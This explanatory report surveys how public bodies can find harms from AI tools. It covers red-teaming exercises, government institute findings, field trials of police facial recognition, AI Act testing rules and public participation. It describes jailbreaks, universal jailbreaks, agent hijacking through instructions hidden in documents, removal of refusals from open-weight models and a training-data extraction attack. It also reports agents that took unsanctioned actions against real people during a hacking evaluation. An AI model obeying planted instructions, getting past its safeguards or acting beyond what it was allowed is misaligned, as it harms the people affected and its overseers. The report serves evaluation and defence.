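Well-known tricks mostly failed, including one that failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a mistake worked much better. When one contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described Qatar's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to organise the event, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' mistaken beliefs. This is probably the event's most useful result for public bodies, because claimants often have the rules slightly wrong and few are hackers.

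The percentages describe attempts that contestants chose to submit, presumably because they thought they had succeeded, so 45% is not the rate at which chatbots get the law wrong. The percentages can't be used to compare companies either, because the organisers left the companies' names off the data, and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a model with extra safeguards, as OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports. The organisers published their findings in 2024 and released a dataset that companies could use as a benchmark, but they left repairs to the companies. The next DEF CON event, which aimed to resemble a realistic evaluation, was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

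Humane Intelligence then ran an exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, as part of NIST's ARIA pilot. It began online in September 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped to run it, report that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models break the rules in deliberately mild scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice or a film guide to reveal the ending. The 30 highest scorers qualified for a second round in October, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had reported that this round would look for flaws in office productivity tools.

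In Arlington the testers attacked products from four owners, who had applied to take part. Their second task was to judge whether NIST's own list of risks from generative AI was a useful guide for testers. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED magazine investigation, the products included Meta's language model Llama and a tool that generates video avatars. About 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. Llama's safeguards held up poorly in several languages other than English, and other products disclosed personal data. Some categories on NIST's list were reportedly too vague to use.

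NIST never published the report. Several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that it had already been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In July 2025 the Trump administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing. Later that year, Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the exercise but left out the findings and referred to the organisers' partner only as an undisclosed part of the US government.

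If the reported number is right, the exercise found many problems. It was also a rare test of official guidance by people trying to follow it. The four owners probably learned something, since company representatives were present. But agencies buying similar office software at the time got nothing from it, and neither did anyone who wanted to correct NIST's categories.

Singapore's government worked with the same nonprofit at about the same time, with a better outcome. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The government announced that a public report would follow in February 2025, and according to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise supplied data for new automated tests.

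### What the government institutes found

Several governments, including Singapore's, now have institutes that test AI models. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Its US counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST. CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

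UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. To test safeguards, the institute's experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. A "jailbreak" is an attack that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. The institute says it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

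The effort needed to break a system varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection that several companies had added. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse improved much more slowly, and basic attacks still broke some systems. More capable models were not much more resistant either. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

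The institute found that "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, are especially hard to protect. This matters to public bodies because a department might choose such a model to keep claimants' data on its own computers. A user with access to the model can cheaply strip out its trained refusals, and the developer cannot repair a copy that it no longer controls. The department therefore gains privacy but has to take on more of the work of protecting the model.

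CAISI has concentrated on agents, and on a weakness called agent hijacking. Agents read emails, websites or files to do their work, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material. For example, an agent that sorts claimants' letters might follow instructions planted in one of them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an analysis that CAISI carried out with UK AISI, several developers and Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

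This kind of comparison could help a public body choose between suppliers, but only to a limited extent, because the institutes mostly test for other things. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists CAISI's aims as promoting the adoption of US AI at home and abroad, following the competition with China, and keeping US systems secure. The British institute's work is broader and includes the effects of AI on society, but its safeguard tests concern deliberate misuse. A benefits office will not learn from either institute whether its chatbot misleads people with a disability.

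Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation of hacking skills. It published an incident report and said it was taking action. A tester can delete a chatbot's bad answer but may be unable to undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email. If a specialist institute can fail to contain a test, a council that tries out an agent on its live records is taking a considerable risk.

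### What a result can prove

Reproducing a failure proves that it exists, which most questionnaires cannot do. A supplier may still argue that few users would ever run into it, but cannot deny that it happens.

A test that finds no failures proves much less. Suppose testers put 300 typical questions to the disability chatbot and get no wrong deadlines. If the true error rate were 1%, testers would still get this result about 5% of the time. So the test is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but weak evidence that it is below 0.5%. At 0.5%, a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year would give 500 wrong deadlines. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones claimants will ask. Red-teamers choose unusual questions on purpose, so their results are poor evidence of how often ordinary users will meet a problem.

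When testers deliberately attack a system, whether they find no flaws depends mainly on how long they keep trying. A team that had spent only an hour on each of the British institute's two systems would have reported the first as broken and the second as secure, although both had a universal jailbreak. A count of flaws is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the testers' hours, skills and level of access. The 139 methods from Arlington, for example, might reflect weak products or very good testers, and the total also depends on whether the judges counted similar attacks as one.

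Comparisons between systems are more reliable when the same people attack each one under the same rules, as in the competition that CAISI analysed. Even then, the ranking applies only to the versions and attacks tested. One lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, meaning that it does not produce a standard score. A department that wants a percentage for its annual report should use a fixed set of test questions, and use red-teaming to decide which questions to include.

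### "Security theater"

The best-known criticism of red-teaming is a paper by Feffer and colleagues, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theatre means measures that reassure people without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues object that companies and governments offer red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, even though the term has no settled meaning. They still recommend using it alongside other methods, including impact assessments.

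President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and required developers of the most advanced models to do it and report the results to the government. But its definition of red-teaming did not specify who should test, what they should look for or what should happen next. In one study of six red-teaming exercises, the goals ranged from national security to "harmful" behaviour in general. Specific examples of what went wrong were public for only three of the exercises, and only one of those had its full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, released. It was often difficult to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

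None of the six exercises led the developer to hold back the model. The paper suggests that this is because an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend stopping a release, while an external team might recommend it but usually has no power to make it happen. The pattern is suggestive, but six cases are not many, and a developer that repairs a flaw has no need to cancel the release. The lack of information about repairs is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed the flaws.

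*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a paper by a Microsoft team, accepts that some scepticism about red-teaming is healthy and answers it with case studies. The team attacks whole products, as a real attacker would, rather than the model alone, and it tries to understand what a product does and where people use it before starting. The paper also says that AI security will never be "solved". On this view, red-teaming should make attacks more expensive, and failing to make them impossible is not a fault. Because Microsoft is describing its own work, the case studies are better evidence of what careful testing looks like than of how common it is.

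UK AISI has firmer evidence for the same idea. The time its testers needed to break the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours after companies added protections and put more effort into finding and closing universal jailbreaks. In 2025 its joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, and UK AISI says this work led to concrete fixes. These results are hard to describe as theatre, but they come from the area where developers have worked hardest, and UK AISI found much less progress elsewhere.

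Kennedy and colleagues propose addressing the conflict of interest by involving the public, with a government body as partner. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise presents public exercises as a way to put communities' own concerns at the centre. But a government partner can also have a conflict of interest, as the unpublished report from Arlington suggests.

Another criticism, made in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), is that testers concentrate too narrowly on technical flaws in models and have lost the older military and security tradition of questioning a whole plan. The Dutch childcare scandal supports this. The tax office had built its model to give non-citizens higher scores, so testers looking for malfunctions would have found none. A test requiring the same score for two applicants who differ only in citizenship would have exposed the problem quickly. Testers who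 were free to question the plan might also have asked why a missing signature could cost a family everything it had received.

Feffer and colleagues seem to be right about much of what companies and governments have called red-teaming, but the British results show that it can be done better. The difference lies mostly in what is done before and after the attack. A public body can avoid the worst of the criticism by deciding beforehand which findings would delay the launch, naming someone who must make sure problems are fixed, and publishing a summary that includes the areas nobody tested.

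### What a public body can attack for itself

A department that buys a chatbot usually buys a general model, then writes its instructions, supplies the documents it draws on and decides which records it can open. Many of the failures that would hurt claimants come from what the department has added, which it can test without knowing how the model works. Testing requires staff who know the rules, some invented claimants and a few days.

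Other tests are out of its reach. Officials cannot see what the developer trained the model on, and they should not be trying to extract weapons instructions from it. The work divides roughly like this:

| Possible failure | Who can test for it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives wrong advice about a benefit | The public body | Staff who know the rules, former claimants |
| The chatbot reveals another person's records | The public body, with its supplier | A copy of the system with invented records |
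| An agent obeys instructions hidden in a letter | The public body for its own set-up; the developer or an institute for the model | A copy with no connection to live systems |
| The model helps somebody to make a weapon | The developer or an institute | Specialists, and sometimes a version without safeguards |
| The model's training has built in a defect | The developer | The training data and the model's internal workings |

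The department may also need the supplier's permission to test a product. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI reduced the weakness only after they published, and it changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. A public body that tests a supplier's product could breach similar terms unless its contract allows the testing. The contract should also say how quickly the supplier must respond to reported weaknesses.

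Finally, the department has to repeat the red-teaming whenever the developer updates the model, which may happen without much notice. A new version can fix an old failure and introduce another. Repeating the tests takes much less work if the testers kept their transcripts, because staff can rerun every attack that once succeeded and spend the rest of their time on new ones.

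## Real-world testing: finding harms by watching the system in use

Red-teaming shows how a system fails when somebody attacks it. Supporters of real-world testing worry more about systems that work as designed and face no attack, but do worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory.

Police facial recognition has proved less accurate on the street than when matching still photographs. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software that police in London and South Wales were using, with the same volunteers in both settings. When the software compared a still photograph with about 178,000 faces, it returned the right person every time. When the volunteers walked past police cameras in the street, it recognised them 89% of the time. Some of that gap exists because live recognition is harder, as the software has only seconds to decide,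 but street conditions also mattered. On the most crowded day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm 77% of the time and taller people 91% of the time, probably because others hid the shorter ones from the camera. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the cameras, and the software at first did much worse with the hastily installed replacement.

Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, watched an earlier version of the system in use. It froze, lagged and crashed when the picture filled with people, although the supplier had known since winning the contract that police would use it on crowds. The cameras also performed worse as daylight faded. Davies and colleagues concluded that the results depended as much on operators and police routines as on the software.

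### Five ways to run a test

A department can choose how many people a test puts at risk. This applies to the hypothetical disability benefit tool discussed earlier, which marks some claims for closer review.

The safest design is to run the tool while hiding its results from officers, who decide claims as they always have. Engineers often call this shadow mode, and Michigan could have tried it with MiDAS. The department can then measure how often the tool and the officers disagree, and whether they disagree more about some groups. It cannot assume that the officers were right, so experienced staff have to re-examine a sample of claims, including some on which both agreed. No claimant gets a worse decision because of the test, though the department does use claimants' data. Mansfield's study used this kind of design. The police ran their cameras as usual while volunteers who were not on the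 police's list walked past, and the researchers later replayed the footage against test lists. They ignored matches with ordinary passers-by because nobody knew who those people were.

In an advisory test, officers see the tool's marks but can ignore them. The department can then learn how officers respond to the marks, which silent running cannot show, and measure how often they follow a wrong one. This puts claimants at some risk, because an officer may accept a mark without thinking. A second officer should decide some of the same claims without seeing the marks. Otherwise, if officers agree with the tool 95% of the time, the department can't tell whether they are deferring to it or would have reached the same decision alone.

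In a pilot, the tool influences real decisions, so everyone who claims at the chosen office bears the risk, but the department can see the full effects, including delays, appeals and letters that people misunderstand. If appeals fall by a fifth, the cause might be the tool, a new manager or an easier batch of claims, and the department needs to compare the results with those of a similar office without the tool to tell the difference. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check before dropping it.

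A randomised comparison deals with this problem better. A computer randomly assigns each claim to be handled with or without the tool, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the tool. About half the claimants bear the risk. The design is hard to defend if the department already has good reason to think one way of working is worse. The results can also be distorted if an officer who handles both groups learns habits from the tool and applies them to every claim. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other avoids this but requires more claims, because claims from the same office tend to resemble each other.

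With staged release, the department applies the tool to perhaps 5% of claims, then 20%, then nearly all, and checks the results before each step. Almost everyone eventually bears some risk, but only this design covers enough claims to reveal rare harms. The department should permanently keep a small random share of claims on the old process so that it still has something to compare the tool with after the last step. Appeals alone are a poor substitute, because people who never opened the decision letter do not appeal.

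### How many cases, and when to stop

A test that is too small can be worse than none, because the department may cite it as proof of safety. Suppose the tool marks 5% of claims wrongly for most people, and the department wants to know whether it errs twice as often, 10% of the time, for a minority that makes up a tenth of claimants. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. The number of minority claims the department must check is then roughly

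n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ k] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the error rate for most claimants, p₂ is the rate for the minority, and k is the number of other claims for each minority claim, which is 9. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two accepted risks. The first bracket comes to 7.84, the second to about 0.095, and the squared difference to 0.0025, so n is about 300. Since one claim in ten comes from the minority, the department has to check about 3,000 claims. Rarer errors require far more:

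| Error rate for most claimants | Doubled rate for the minority | Minority claims to check | All claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 130 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 4% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,600 | 16,000 |

A pilot of 500 claims would include only 50 from the minority, and would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. If staff pick equal numbers from each group, they need about 430 from each, or 860 claims in total instead of 3,000.

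Mansfield reports that only seven volunteers set off a false match at the software's default setting. Four were Asian, three were Black and none was White, a difference that was not statistically significant. At a looser setting, 22 Black, eight Asian and three White volunteers set off false matches, and the difference was significant. Seven people are too few to rule out a real difference at the default setting, so the lack of a significant result there is only weak evidence that the software is unbiased.

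The department also has to decide beforehand what will make it stop the test. Some events should halt it at once, such as the tool cutting off a claimant who has no other income. For ordinary errors, the department can set a limit. Suppose staff check claims in batches of 100, and the department halts the test if any batch contains ten or more errors. If the true error rate is the expected 5%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 3% of batches. If the true rate is 10%, about 55% of batches will trigger it, and at 15%, about 94% will.

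Over ten batches, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%. This is tolerable for a rule that protects claimants, because a false alarm only pauses the test for a few days. It isn't tolerable for declaring success, because a team that checks the results every week and ends the test the first time they look good will eventually get a good week by chance. The rule should therefore set the size of the test in advance, along with the triggers for halting it, and name someone outside the project team who can halt it.

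### Sandboxes and testing under the AI Act

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where developers build and test an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before it goes on the market or into use. The developer and the regulator agree on a plan, which can include tests on real cases. The regulator can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. The developer stays liable for damage to others, but regulators will not fine a developer that follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

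The amending regulation moved the deadline for the national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's briefing, 2026). The EU's AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole Union, and must give small and medium-sized firms priority access to it, according to the European Parliament's summary.

Because sandboxes can be complex for developers to enter, the AI Act also lets them test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside one, Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. Article 60, which contains the rules, at first covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as benefits and policing. The 2026 amendments widened the framework from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

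Under Article 60 the developer sends a plan to the market surveillance authority and registers the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The authority may inspect without warning. After a serious incident the developer must fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

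People in the test must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. Consent is not required in law enforcement, where asking for it might make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

The time limit can make the sample too small. A department that receives 1,000 claims a month would see 6,000 in six months, enough to detect a doubling from 5%. With the extension to a year, it would see 12,000, enough to detect a doubling from 2% but not from 1%. Asking for consent may also leave out the people the tool is most likely to harm, because claimants who are ill, moving house or afraid of the benefits office are less likely to sign a form. A department could partly correct for this by first running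 the tool on past claims without using its results, if data protection law allows it.

### A sandbox for medical AI

The UK regulator for medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run a sandbox called AI Airlock since 2024. Its first phase ended in March 2025 and produced four case studies and an independent evaluation (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). Regulators and companies examined products in round-table simulations and virtual tests (MHRA, *Exploring AI in healthcare*, 2025). These methods are very different from a trial on a ward and presumably put few patients at risk.

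MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes. Its recommendations mostly concern the rules. They include guidance on plans in which a developer states beforehand how it will update a device after approval, which matters because today's rules were written for devices that rarely change. The report also recommends performance measures for AI that analyses samples such as blood, and updates to the agency's guidance on a product's intended purpose and on when software counts as a medical device.

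The Airlock thus provides better evidence of gaps in regulation than of harm to patients. The MHRA cautions in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the tests are only a snapshot of the checks each product must undergo. The reports are not formal guidance, so hospitals and developers will benefit mainly if the agency turns the recommendations into rules. The health department has provided £3.6 million, and the MHRA plans a third phase.

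### Police facial recognition in South Wales and London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a possible match, an operator compares the two pictures and decides whether to send officers to stop the person. South Wales Police began using the technology at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

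| Trial | Possible matches | Confirmed correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, first version of the software | 2,710 | 94 | 3% |
| South Wales, second version | 146 | 38 | 26% |
| London, six deployments | 42 | 8 | 19% |

In South Wales, a "confirmed" match was one that the operator judged to be right, and operators left about a quarter of the matches undecided. In London, it was one where officers had stopped the person and checked who they were, which is much stronger evidence.

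The improvement in South Wales looks large, and Davies and colleagues attribute it to both the new software and the operators' growing familiarity with the settings. The size of the watchlist and the crowds also changed from event to event. Without a proper comparison, nobody can say how much the software contributed.

In London the operators rejected 16 of the 42 matches as not credible and tried to have the other 26 people stopped. Four of them disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, and 14 of those were the wrong person, even though human checking had already removed more than a third of the matches. Fussey and Murray noticed that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

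Police forces often quote a much more flattering figure, the share of all passers-by whom the software wrongly flags. Both figures can be correct. Mansfield estimated that the later software would wrongly flag about one person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. If 60,000 people walk past, that makes about ten false alerts. If ten of those people are on the watchlist, the software will find about nine of them, and roughly half its alerts will be right. If only one person is on the watchlist, about 8% of the alerts will be right. A field trial shows which situation the police are in.

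The London trials were less useful for deciding whether the cameras help fight crime. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for answering that question. In Soho, the police justified the cameras by citing violent offences that peaked between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., but used them during working hours on a Monday and a Tuesday.

More recent pilots have produced very few false alerts. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert, though the force had not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. A rail trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces, also with one false match. According to Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. The technology is still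 spreading, which suggests that nobody had agreed beforehand what result would count as failure.

### Two tests of the same supplier's software

Essex Police uses software from another supplier, Corsight, and commissioned two independent tests of it. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) ran the software on the footage that Mansfield had collected in 2022, and it recognised 89% of the volunteers. Researchers from the University of Cambridge paid actors to walk past the force's own cameras, and the system recognised 50.7% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The gap is a strong argument for testing a system where the police will use it, because results from old footage of Oxford Street and Cardiff may not predict how well the software will work from a camera van in Essex.

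In both tests the software was best at recognising Black men. The Cambridge researchers found a statistically significant racial difference, while the laboratory did not, although its recognition rates ranged from 94% for Black men to 86% for white men. If the effect is real, a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white man. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that neither study found that the software wrongly flags any group excessively. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, but six people are too few to show whether the software misidentifies Black people more often.

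The force stopped using the cameras after it received the Cambridge results and asked the supplier, a scientific adviser and a local ethics committee for advice. The test changed what a public body did, though in April 2026 the force went back to much the same practice at a threshold it considered fair. The supplier later announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Those figures cannot include the people the cameras missed, because nobody knows how many of them walked past. The police need volunteers or actors to find that out.

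### Testing on people who cannot refuse

Critics object that a pilot is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. In London, the cameras were often hard to avoid. In Stratford, east London, avoiding them meant an 18-minute detour on foot or buying a ticket to walk through the Underground station. One morning in Soho, people reached the signs only after they had passed the cameras.

In Romford, also in east London, officers stopped people who turned away from the cameras. Fussey and Murray contrast this with medical research, where people have a right to walk away. The police treated avoidance as a possible ground for suspicion. On the first day in Romford, officers made eight arrests, only two of which resulted from a camera alert. The test ended early because too many officers were busy with arrests of people who had avoided the cameras. In South Wales, the Court of Appeal later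 ruled the police's deployments unlawful.

Supporters reply that the alternative to a pilot is often a full launch, which exposes everyone to the system, as in Michigan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also found that the public supports police use of facial recognition, but only if it is accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy (ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*). That support is a reason for the police to run trials, but it doesn't mean that a person whom an officer stops by mistake has consented.

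Changing the test is the better answer. Fussey and Murray mention trials in Berlin, which used a watchlist of volunteers, and in the United States, where researchers measured how well the cameras worked and the police did not act on the results. Both would have met the AI Act's later condition that a police test without consent must not harm anyone, but the London trials, which led to arrests, would not have.

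A benefits office can apply the same idea. During a test, it can promise that no one will lose money because of the tool, have every refusal reviewed by an officer who has not seen the mark, and tell claimants how to have their case decided without the tool. It can also give an outside committee the right to see the results as they come in. The Essex force adopted its ethics committee's recommendations, but the committee could only advise. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police had scanned 2.5 million people by the time the force paused.

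These safeguards do not remove the objection when a pilot is meant to measure how much harm the tool does. A department that measures wrongful refusals by letting them happen leaves some people without money they are owed. It can find most of those errors by running the tool silently first. Before it starts a live pilot, it should have to say what it still needs to learn that silent running could not show.

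## Public participation: finding harms by asking the people affected

A silent run of the disability tool would show how often it disagrees with officers, but not what claimants do when their money stops or whether they think software should rank them at all. Supporters of public participation want officials to ask claimants about these things, for two reasons that lead to rather different kinds of participation.

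One reason to ask affected people is that they know things officials don't. Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation, described an early example in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Planners in Denver working on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, saw that local shops overcharged residents and assumed that the residents needed consumer education. Residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up new credit institutions instead.

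The other reason is that people have a right to a say in how the government treats them, whatever they know. Some supporters add that governments need the public's consent to function. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent but disagree about whom to trust with it. Rose works on AI at IBM, which would benefit from wider use of AI, and thinks that involving the public would ease people's anxiety and increase their use of AI.

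A department that consults people to learn how an AI tool could harm them needs a few participants with relevant experience, and it can learn from them without giving them a say in the decision. If it consults people because they have a right to take part, it has to choose participants fairly and let them influence the decision. For example, interviews with eight disability claimants might uncover a serious flaw in a tool, but the department could not then say that claimants had agreed to its use.

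### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein ranked participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power it gives citizens. The bottom rung is manipulation, where officials put people on advisory committees to win their support. The next rung is therapy, where officials treat a complaint as a defect in the person who makes it. In her example, a Pennsylvania hospital sent a seriously ill baby home and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to a local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

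She called the next three rungs "tokenism". On these, officials inform people, consult them, or placate them with seats that let them advise but not decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, where they share decisions with officials (partnership), hold most of the votes (delegated power) or run the programme (citizen control).

The forms of participation that governments now use for AI fit on this ladder fairly well. For the disability tool, they might look like this:

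| Form | What the department would do | Who takes part | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell claimants that it uses the tool | Nobody, though people can react | Informing |
| Written comment | Publish its plan and invite replies | Anyone who hears of it and has time to write | Consultation |
| User feedback | Let claimants and officers report problems | People who already deal with the tool | Consultation |
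| Standing advisory council | Show its plans to a permanent group | People whom officials or politicians appoint | Placation |
| Citizens' jury or assembly | Ask a group to hear evidence and make recommendations | Members of the public, chosen by lottery | Usually placation |
| Shared decision | Start only if the participants agree | Representatives whom claimants choose, or a lottery | Partnership or higher |

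US federal rules require agencies to seek user feedback on high-impact AI. This feedback comes from people with direct experience of a system, but usually only after it has started to affect them. An advisory council can give its opinion earlier, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did on Smart Check before the pilot. The UK government has had a Responsible AI Advisory Panel since March 2026. Tennison (2026), who chairs it, explains in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that it draws on frontline public workers, industry, academia and civil society. The panel is itself a pilot and has begun to advise teams on projects such as AI tutoring for pupils. Its announced membership has no category for people who simply use public services.

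The ladder measures how much power citizens have, which is different from how useful their participation is. Denver's residents were only on the consultation rung, yet they changed the plan. Arnstein also cautions that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. For example, a disability charity and a taxpayers' group would want different things from the same tool.

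### Panels chosen by lottery

Organisers of a citizens' jury or assembly invite a random sample of the population, then choose members by lot from those who accept. Members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises research finding that such groups deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate by framing an issue in a particular way. This is good evidence about the discussions, but it doesn't show whether governments act on the recommendations.

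The European Commission ran a large panel of this kind in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and produced 23 recommendations. AI was one of many topics, along with media literacy, social cohesion and preparing for crises. More than 500 local events contributed further ideas. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work on democratic resilience, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

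In Ireland, the youth council NYCI held citizens' juries of young people. Its report, *Irish Young People Decode AI* (2026), includes requests specific enough for a minister to grant or refuse. The jurors want the government to limit advertising aimed at children by bringing Section 30 of the Data Protection Act into force, and they want AI tools to disclose the sources behind their answers. An Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

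The organisers of an assembly can shape the result before discussion begins. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls dependence on sponsors the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, because sponsors choose the experts, the priorities and the pace. Members also tend to accept the question they are given. If the department asked a jury how to make the disability tool fairer, the jury might never discuss whether the department should use the tool at all.

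### The public writes rules for a chatbot

The AI company Anthropic trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff wrote that list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write another for a chatbot.

Participants submitted statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's statements online. The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles. They trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

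The experiment showed that a developer can turn a large group's opinions into training material without making the model worse. But it is less clear how much of what people asked for reached the model, because the researchers chose the wording. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the results but notes that the process is a kind of majority rule. A principle that matters greatly to blind users might attract few votes from everyone else.

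Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but in 2024 it used one principle from the work, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. The company asked for views and then decided which to use, so the process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public much more power over AI constitutions. A council of 100 people, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from texts submitted by AI laboratories, research organisations and anyone with 100,000 signatures, and only models that followed one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. Government and industry experts would write the training materials, so the council could still adopt their views.

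### City boards that review police technology

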